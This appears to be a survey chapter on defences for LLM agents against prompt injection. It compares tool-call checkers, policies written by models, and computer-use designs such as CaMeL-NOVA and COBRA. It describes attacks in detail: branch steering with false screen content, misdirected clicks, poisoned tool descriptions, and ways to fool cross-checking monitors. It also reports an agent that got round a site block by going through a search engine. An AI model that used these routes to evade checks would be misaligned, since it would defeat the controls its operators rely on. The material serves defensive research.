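AgentCap only allows or blocks tool calls, so it leaves any message hidden in the wording of a ledger note intact. PACE can rewrite values, but in the AgentDyn sample it proposed 5,842 cuts and never carried out a rewrite. FORGE also mostly allows or blocks, but it can add a password to a web request after the model has written the request, so the model never sees the password.

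FORGE can also force a model to rewrite its own text. In one demonstration, a manager asks a personal assistant whether Alex is free this week. A rule blocks the first reply because it mentions doctor's appointments. The model then writes a new reply using only the rejected text and the reason it was rejected. It can't see Alex's files, so it can leave out details but can't look up more. A language model judges whether a reply reveals too much, so this rule can fail in ways that a rule about addresses can't.

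CXI, described in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), comes closest of these systems to full rebuilding. Trusted software assembles the call field by field. It may take a file path from an error log once a validator has checked the path, but it can't use the log to fill the field that records whether someone approved the change. The software then computes a fingerprint of the complete action, and any later alteration cancels the approval. This closes the gap between checking a value and using it, which AgentCap leaves its trusted software to handle.

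Santos-Grueiro also tested a format check without these rules. In all 192 test cases, correctly formatted calls still let untrusted text fill a protected field, while none did with CXI. In a live test on 400 coding tasks, CXI let through no unauthorised action, but the agent completed only 231 tasks. It produced unreadable output in 73, lacked authorisation for its changes in 61 and made authorised changes that failed the task in 35.

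### Actions and history that the layer misses

FORGE guarantees that no forbidden action runs if every relevant action passes through it and its record of events is accurate. Both conditions are hard to meet in full. FORGE covers the tool systems of several agent frameworks and two common libraries for web requests, but code that opens its own network connection bypasses it. PACE can't detect calls that a tool makes internally. If the company's agent can also run its own programs, and those programs can reach the bank, even a perfect check on the payment tool is of little use.

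The agent's final answer can do harm even without a tool call. In one AgentDojo attack, the attacker wants the agent to recommend a particular hotel. FORGE did not check the agent's answers, and this attack accounted for every case in which an attacker still got the intended result under the two policies in the table. Once the researchers stopped counting calls that FORGE had blocked, the attack success rates were 0.3% for the FIDES policy and 0.2% for the provenance policy.

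The rules can miss an attack if the event graph lacks an arrow, or block legitimate work if it has an unnecessary one. Like FIDES, FORGE accepts unnecessary arrows by assuming that a model's output depends on everything in its context. PACE also searches calls for copies of secret values, including copies in common encodings. This search can miss a paraphrase, a translation or a short fragment, and a short secret such as a two-digit number may match harmless text. AgentCap does not yet track sources through long-term memory, so a planted sentence could lose its untrusted label when the agent saves it and reads it again in a later session.

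### Rules that miss the user's intention

A flawed policy can allow harmful tool calls even when it is enforced perfectly. In one of FORGE's failures, a user wanted a highly rated hotel below a certain price, and the attacker wanted the agent to book the most expensive one for the same dates. The provenance policy had no rule about price or rating, so it allowed the booking. Similarly, the hand-written airline policy requires the customer's confirmation before a booking or cancellation but accepts a confirmation from anywhere in the conversation, so confirming one change could count as confirming another.

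AgentCap's example policy protects the recipient of a payment but not the amount, so it would allow the false $4,840 to Harrow Paper, as the approved-payee list would.

Software can find some of these mistakes before the agent runs. AgentCap's analyser found that no agent could ever get permission to delete a customer record, because one rule required a permission that another ruled out. Santos-Grueiro reviewed the policies for 24 kinds of action and initially found 18 problems, nine of them serious, including approvals in free text. Such checks can detect contradictions and unprotected fields, but not whether the company meant to allow a payment.

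### Rules translated by a model

Most organisations have their rules in ordinary language, and few employees can write Datalog. A language model can translate the rules into Datalog before the agent starts work, so the model doesn't read the emails and web pages that the agent reads later. It may still read other material from outsiders. The method in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) translates tool definitions as well as the agent's instructions, so an untrustworthy tool supplier might be able to influence the rules.

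Palumbo and colleagues had a model translate the airline's rules five times and tested each version on three tasks, with five trials per task. The hand-written policy and two of the translations passed every trial, but the worst translation passed only 10 of 15. Most of the failures came from one misreading. Under the airline's rules, a reason such as illness matters only when the customer relies on travel insurance. The translations required a reason for every cancellation, including those that the airline allowed on other grounds.

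The researchers had tried to prevent such errors by comparing each translation with a model's judgement of recorded calls, and every translation had passed. But the recordings contained only three attempted cancellations, all of which broke the rules, so a policy that banned every cancellation would also have passed. The translator and the judge were the same model, so a misreading they shared would not show up as a disagreement. Better test cases would include actions the policy should allow.

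An overly strict rule comes to light when a customer complains, but a missing prohibition may go unnoticed until someone exploits it. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) reports that when a model translates requirements directly into policies, it leaves out prohibitions and parts of conditions. The paper proposes breaking each requirement into parts, checking them against a schema and running automated tests on the result.

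*AutoCedar* (2026) first turns the requirements into small formal statements for a person to review. A model then writes the policy and revises it until a verifier finds no mismatches with those statements. The final policy was equivalent to an independently prepared one in 178 of 200 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. The verifier can prove that a policy matches the reviewed statements, but the reviewer has to catch any errors in the statements themselves.

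## Agents that work through a screen

The action checks described so far rely on named tools. A payment tool has fields for the payee and the amount, so a program can read both before any money moves. Many services offer no such tool, so some agents use a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen, moving the mouse and typing. If the company's agent pays Harrow Paper through the bank's website, its last request may be only a click at a point 640 pixels across and 410 down.

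### Why a click is hard to check

A click at the same point on the screen could close a notice on one page and confirm a transfer on the next. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*, point out that a rule about browser actions needs a trusted way to work out what each action will do on the current page. A company wants rules about payments, but the software receives only mouse positions and keystrokes. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *ceLLMate*, call this mismatch the semantic gap. Blocking one kind of action doesn't solve this problem. When Meng and colleagues barred an agent from opening a site directly, it reached the site through a search engine.

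Restricting the model's output to numbers doesn't help, because click coordinates are already numbers. On a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a click can select any of about 2.1 million points, all of them valid.

Planning is also harder for an agent that uses a screen. A planner with named tools can work from the tools' descriptions without ever reading an email. An agent that uses a screen normally looks at a new screenshot before each action to find the next button, and that screenshot may include advertisements, reviews and messages that outsiders wrote. Keeping the planner away from untrusted material therefore seems to require hiding the whole screen from it.

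### A plan written without seeing the screen

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built an agent whose planner never sees the screen. Their system, CaMeL-NOVA, extends CaMeL, in which the planner turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads anything else. It works in four steps:

1. The planner writes a complete program, with a branch for each situation it expects the agent to meet.
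2. As the program runs, a quarantined model that can interpret images describes the screen.
3. A separate query compares that description with a condition the planner wrote in advance, such as "a cookie notice is visible". The answer is in effect yes or no.
4. The program follows the branch for that answer. If the branch includes a click, the quarantined model finds the coordinates of the control that the plan describes.

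The planner never receives the descriptions, the answers or the coordinates, so nothing on the screen can persuade it to add a step.

A plan can stay short even when many interruptions are possible, because the program can check for each one in turn, deal with it and return to the main route. Ten checks can cover all 1,024 (2^10) combinations of ten interruptions that may or may not appear. Foerster and colleagues put common routines of this kind, such as dismissing cookie notices and recovering from failed clicks, into the planner's standing instructions.

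Plans for computer tasks are still much larger than plans for named tools. CaMeL-NOVA's plans for computer tasks averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, while CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo averaged 4.9 and 3.7. About half of the steps in the computer-task plans were fallbacks that did not run. In AgentDojo, 79% of the branch conditions depended only on the program's own values, such as a loop counter, compared with 9% for computer tasks. The other conditions in computer tasks depended on what the agent saw or on whether an earlier action had worked.

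### How many tasks the plans complete

Foerster and colleagues tested CaMeL-NOVA on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop programs such as browsers, spreadsheets and image editors. Claude Sonnet 4.5, working normally with a limit of 15 steps, had solved 109 tasks. With Sonnet as the quarantined model, CaMeL-NOVA solved 31 of those tasks (28%) on the first attempt and 62 (57%) in at least one of five attempts.

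Scoring an agent by its best of five attempts assumes that something can recognise the successful attempt and that the failed ones do no lasting damage. Those assumptions may be reasonable for changing a font, but not for paying Harrow, because an attempt that fails after the click on "Confirm" may already have sent the money.

The researchers also report that the design improved a small open model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, by up to 19%, but this compares three attempts with the design to one attempt by the model alone. On first attempts, CaMeL-NOVA solved 51 of the 339 OSWorld tasks that can be scored automatically, fewer than the 60 the small model solved by itself.

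Two other groups measured larger drops in task completion. Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CUA*, tested the design on 400 tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites. It completed 13% of them, compared with 55% for an ordinary agent. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, found 8% against 58% on 36 OSWorld tasks. Both groups were comparing the design with their own systems, so they had less reason to tune it, but both found a large drop.

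The planner matters more than the model that reads the screen. Three very different screen-reading models scored 65% to 68% on the same 60 tasks, counting the best of five attempts. When Foerster and colleagues compared nine planners on 17 tasks, the best, GPT-5, solved 12 and the weakest solved 4. Weaker planners left out fallbacks or had only one strategy for navigating a complicated program.

Writing the whole plan at once also saves tokens. CaMeL-NOVA used 1.9 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. A version based on FIDES, which calls the planner again at every step, completed about as many tasks but used 29.6 times as many.

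### False content that selects a permitted branch

CaMeL-NOVA isolates its planner, so untrusted content can't add an action to the program. This gives it control-flow integrity. But the program still depends on the quarantined model's output. In branch steering, false content on the screen makes the agent take a branch that the plan already allows.

Suppose the company's plan is to confirm the payment if the bank's page shows the expected payee, and otherwise to stop and ask. If something on the page causes the quarantined model to report the expected payee when the form contains another, the program takes the "confirm" branch. The money then goes to the wrong account, even though every action in that branch comes from the planner.

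This is a failure of data-flow integrity, like the false address that redirected Bob's document. The address only set a value in the action, but here the untrusted data also determine which action runs. Seip and colleagues argue that even a one-bit answer can be enough to select a harmful branch. On average, 24 branches in a CaMeL-NOVA plan depended on a model's output. CaMeL can check the recipient before it sends an email, but a click has no recipient, so Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's policies.

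An attacker's possible gains depend on the agent's plan. According to Foerster and colleagues, one false answer can send the agent to the wrong website or make its task fail. Diverting a transfer is harder because the user's task must already include one, the agent must be logged in, and the attacker has to falsify at least two answers consistently. An agent paying bills therefore always has a payment branch to exploit, unlike one looking up a shop's opening hours.

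A click can also go wrong after the program has chosen the right branch. Choudhary and colleagues divide each step into two stages:

a = Generate(U, H, o)

ℓ = Ground(a, o)

In the first stage, the agent uses the user's request U, its history H and the current screen o to choose an action a, such as "click the upvote button". The second stage, called grounding, turns that action into mouse and keyboard commands ℓ. Grounding integrity requires the commands to reach the intended control no matter what the untrusted parts of the screen contain.

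CaMeL-NOVA's design lacks this property because its quarantined model looks at the whole screen to find the coordinates. In a test by Choudhary and colleagues, the user wanted to upvote a forum post, but misleading content made the agent downvote a different post in 4 of 5 runs. The plan, branch and intended action were all correct.

### Checking one model's view against another

Foerster and colleagues tried to catch false reports by checking them against a second source. One check compared the quarantined model's report with the page's underlying structure, which lists its text, links and buttons. A stronger version added another model that examined the screenshot independently.

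The first check caught 6 of 10 attacks that imitated an ordinary part of a web page. The stronger version caught 5 of 10, but it faced a more advanced form of the attack, so the two figures don't show which check is better. A separate attack, which altered an image, got past even the stronger version.

On 17 harmless tasks, with up to five attempts at each, the first check also raised false alarms on 4 and the second on 3. Most of these came from genuine cookie notices that the checks misclassified as fake. If 10 tasks in 1,000 involved an attack, the stronger check would catch about 5 attacks and interrupt about 175 harmless tasks. The samples are too small for these rates to be precise, but a company would probably switch off a check that was wrong this often.

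An attacker who controls part of a web page can influence both its appearance and its structure. The second source in these checks is therefore less independent than the company's own purchase order for $1,840 worth of paper, which the attacker cannot change.

### Limits fixed for each branch

COBRA, described in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026), allows for false answers from the quarantined model by limiting what each branch can do. It checks the web request that a click triggers rather than the click itself. When a person or an agent confirms a payment on a website, for example, the browser sends the bank a request containing the operation and its details. Meng and colleagues had already used such requests to enforce rules on browser agents, and COBRA adapts their software.

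COBRA sets its limits before the agent sees any untrusted content:

1. The planner writes a branching program from the user's request and from descriptions of websites and tools that the user has approved.
2. If the task needs a critical value that neither the request nor a permitted source can supply, COBRA asks the user for it.
3. An ordinary program identifies every branch, and the planner model then lists the destinations, operations and values that each branch may use.
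4. During the task, the quarantined model reports what is on the screen in a fixed format, such as a number or a date. Software checks each value against the limits and selects the branch.
5. Two proxies, programs that sit between the agent and the outside world, compare every web request and tool call with the limits of the current branch.

The tool calls use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for services to offer tools to models. Many tasks can mix clicks and tool calls, so COBRA applies the same limits to both. Otherwise an attacker could use one to perform an operation forbidden in the other.

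Suppose the company asks the agent to pay Harrow's invoice only if it does not exceed the $1,840 ordered. The payment branch can then allow one operation, a transfer of up to $1,840 to Harrow's account. If false content makes the quarantined model report $1,840 while the form contains $4,840, the program may enter the payment branch, but the proxy will block the transfer. This works only if the approved description of the bank's website identifies the fields for the account and the amount. The limit must also come from the company's request, because taking it from the invoice would raise it to $4,840.

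When one branch lies inside another, both sets of limits apply:

allowed in inner branch = allowed in outer branch ∩ allowed by inner limits

If the outer branch allows transfers of up to $5,000 to any approved supplier, and the inner one allows transfers of up to $1,840 to Harrow, the agent in the inner branch can only pay Harrow, and only up to $1,840. COBRA restores the outer limits when the agent leaves the inner branch, so a permission to pay doesn't stay active while the agent does something else.

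### Results on STEER-Bench

Zingrillo and colleagues built STEER-Bench, a benchmark for branch steering with 101 tasks in nine domains, including bank transfers, warehouse logistics and changes to medicine doses. Some tasks face several kinds of attack, which makes 199 attack cases. Attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against a standard agent, 89.5% against Foerster and colleagues' design, which has a separate planner, and never against COBRA.

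The first two figures come from only 74 of the 199 cases, because the other cases need features that those agents lack. The standard agent also ran on UI-TARS-1.5-7B, so 94.4% is a poor guide to current frontier models. Seip and colleagues gave ten difficult attack tasks of their own to newer models with their default safeguards on. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten. Claude Sonnet 5 failed two, both times by sending a sales report to an impostor whose email address resembled a colleague's.

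The researchers ran each COBRA case twice, once with the full system and once without the protection the case was meant to test. The table gives the attack success rate without that protection. The rate with the full system was always zero.

| What the attack cases test | Cases | Success without that protection |
|---|---|---|
| Values in a web request | 26 | 100% |
| Destination of a web request | 24 | 100% |
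| Tool calls and their values | 15 | 67% |
| Moving an operation between web requests and tool calls | 72 | 100% |
| Source of a critical value | 33 | 55% |
| Changes to an approved description | 5 | 80% |
| Actions outside the plan | 9 | 67% |
| Permissions left over from an earlier branch | 10 | 100% |
| Limits combined across nested branches | 5 | 80% |

Where the rate stayed below 100%, another check still blocked some attacks. The comparison is good evidence that each protection helps. It is weaker evidence about attacks that COBRA's designers didn't anticipate, because they wrote the test cases themselves and counted an attack as successful when an action broke the limits in force. They also assumed that attackers know how COBRA works but can't see or adapt to the plan for a particular task. Foerster and colleagues had assumed that an attacker could roughly predict the plan.

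In runs without attacks, COBRA kept 97% of the utility of the agent with a separate planner, which had already lost some utility because its planner was isolated. COBRA wrongly blocked four of 138 harmless runs, all because limits from nested or successive branches combined too strictly.

The drop in performance is larger when COBRA is compared with ordinary agents. On 361 tasks from a version of OSWorld with MCP tools, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% as an ordinary agent and 38.8% when it filled both roles in COBRA, each in the best of five attempts. The open model Kimi K2.5 fell from 42.1% to 25.5%. Adding GPT-5 as the planner for UI-TARS-1.5-7B raised completion from 23.5% to 36.8%, so the design can help a small model that plans badly, but a capable model loses more performance from planning without seeing the screen.

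Some of that loss comes from plans that don't cover a situation that comes up. COBRA can reduce it by writing five plans, each with a different strategy, and merging them into one program before the task starts. With GPT-5 and UI-TARS, this raised the number of tasks completed on the first attempt from 78 to 105. For actions such as payments, improving first-attempt success is more useful than improving the score over five attempts.

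### Attacks from other benchmarks

Zingrillo and colleagues also tested COBRA on 1,312 attacks from four existing benchmarks. They judged 1,259 to be within the scope of its protections, and none of those succeeded. The test had limited variety, because 1,210 of the attacks came from one benchmark, MCPTox, in which malicious tool descriptions try to change the agent's tool calls.

COBRA completed 79% of the legitimate tasks in MCPTox while under attack, compared with 100% for an agent without the checks. Most of the failures came from poor plans, and the proxy blocked few legitimate calls. COBRA completed all of the harmless versions of the benchmark tasks.

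Of the 53 out-of-scope attacks, 30 used channels that the proxies don't inspect, such as direct email. The fixed plan still stopped these because it contained no actions that used those channels. The other 23 show more serious gaps. In 13, a compromised server received a normal tool call and did something harmful with it. Two depended on the meaning of free text in a permitted message, and eight exploited other parts of the software.

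Tests on WASP, a benchmark of attacks on web agents, show how much COBRA depends on approved site descriptions. Without these descriptions, COBRA can restrict which websites the agent contacts but not what it does there. In that setup, it blocked all 5 attacks that involved another website but none of the 14 that used an unauthorised operation on the same site. For example, a user might want only to post a comment on a programming site, while the attacker wants the agent to add a key on that same site that gives outsiders access to a project. With approved descriptions, COBRA blocked all 19 attacks.

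### What the proxies cannot check

COBRA's limits on values apply only to information that appears in a web request or an MCP call. This leaves several kinds of harm outside the guarantee:

- **Effects without a web request.** A desktop program can change or delete a file directly, and an email program can send a message through a separate protocol. The plan still restricts which actions the agent may start, but no proxy checks their details.
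- **Values that appear only on the screen.** A checkout request may list the items and leave out the total. COBRA then has to read the price from the page, where it may confuse the shop's price with one in an advertisement.
- **The meaning of free text.** Two comments sent to the same address may differ only in that one is offensive.
- **Hidden effects on a server.** A proxy can check what the agent sends but not what a compromised service does with it.
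- **Sites without an approved description.** The agent can perform any operation on a permitted site that its current branch leads it to.

The last gap could be the most common, since few websites publish such descriptions. Meng and colleagues propose that site owners publish them as "agent sitemaps", which list the web requests a site accepts and what each one does. Zingrillo and colleagues wrote a program that explores a site and drafts a sitemap for it. Its drafts contained every necessary operation for 18 of 25 tasks on various websites and 18 of 26 tasks on a Reddit-style forum. A person still has to review each draft. If an approved description changes, even in its explanatory text, COBRA stops using it until the user approves the new version.

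Site owners may not want to help. Zingrillo and colleagues note that some earn money from advertisements that only human visitors see.

### Letting the planner see part of the screen

Much of the lost utility comes from planning without seeing the screen, so other designs show the planner the trusted parts of it. Nikolić and colleagues do this with their placeholders for outside material. Secure-CUA, a system by Choudhary and colleagues, also masks untrusted regions. Its planner writes a short program before each action instead of one long plan. The program fixes which questions the quarantined model will answer and how the answers may affect the action. A separate model uses the masked screen to find the button to click, which is meant to prevent the misdirected clicks described above.

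Secure-CUA completed 53.6% of the 400 WebArena tasks, 1.6 points below the ordinary agent, but it took about three times as long. Choudhary and colleagues ran these tests without attacks and base their case for its security on its design. They assume that all attacker-controlled content is labelled correctly, and in their tests people wrote the labelling rules by hand.

Automatic labelling is possible but unreliable. Nikolić and colleagues had a model infer the untrusted regions from a page's structure, with all the text removed so that it could not influence the model. The model missed none of the groups of untrusted elements on Reddit, 5.8% on Booking.com and 8.5% on GitLab. Seip and colleagues tested the same method with other models on 115 web pages, counting individual items rather than groups, and found that the method left 37% to 44% of the untrusted free text visible.

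Seip and colleagues' own system, SA-CUA, starts by masking everything and reveals only what its rules identify as trusted. It left no untrusted free text visible, but it hid more than half of the trusted items. For a payment, it is better to hide too much than too little, because a hidden button makes the task fail, while a visible injection may redirect the money.

SA-CUA can also accept a value from an untrusted region after comparing it with a trusted source. One component works out what the value should be without seeing the untrusted one, and an ordinary program then checks whether the two match. An attacker can make the check fail but can't get a value they chose accepted. The comparison between Harrow's invoice and the purchase order works the same way. On 65 tasks with planted instructions, SA-CUA completed 86% with no successful attack, while an unprotected agent completed 95% and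 fell for 46% of the attacks in at least one of three runs. On the 36 ordinary OSWorld tasks, SA-CUA completed only 31% with the same model, against 58% for the unprotected agent, partly because many tasks involve information that no other source can confirm.

### Replacing the screen with named operations

Piet and colleagues argue that agents should avoid the screen where they can. They propose giving each website a trusted set of named operations, so the planner can write a program, as CaMeL does for ordinary tools. By their analysis, a fixed program could complete 81% of WebArena's tasks without a model reading anything at run time. The rest would need a model only to interpret text, for instance to summarise reviews.

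Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built such an agent, Baya, and describe it in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*. Baya completed 77.8% of 581 tasks from a corrected version of WebArena, compared with 55.1% for an agent that used only a browser. An ordinary agent with the same kind of named operations completed 66.7%, so about half of the gain came from having those operations. No attack from WASP succeeded against Baya, while 25.5% succeeded against the browser agent. Baya was slower, at about 327 seconds per task against 60.

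Someone has to build the operations first, and Chow and colleagues did so by hand for each website, filling gaps in the official interfaces with small programs that operate the page. They also had to document rules that the sites had left out, such as having to choose a size before adding a shirt to the basket. Baya isn't designed to protect data flow, so a seller's false product details could still lead it to buy the wrong item. But named operations allow a developer to add a rule about the product or the price, because the call again has fields that a program can read.
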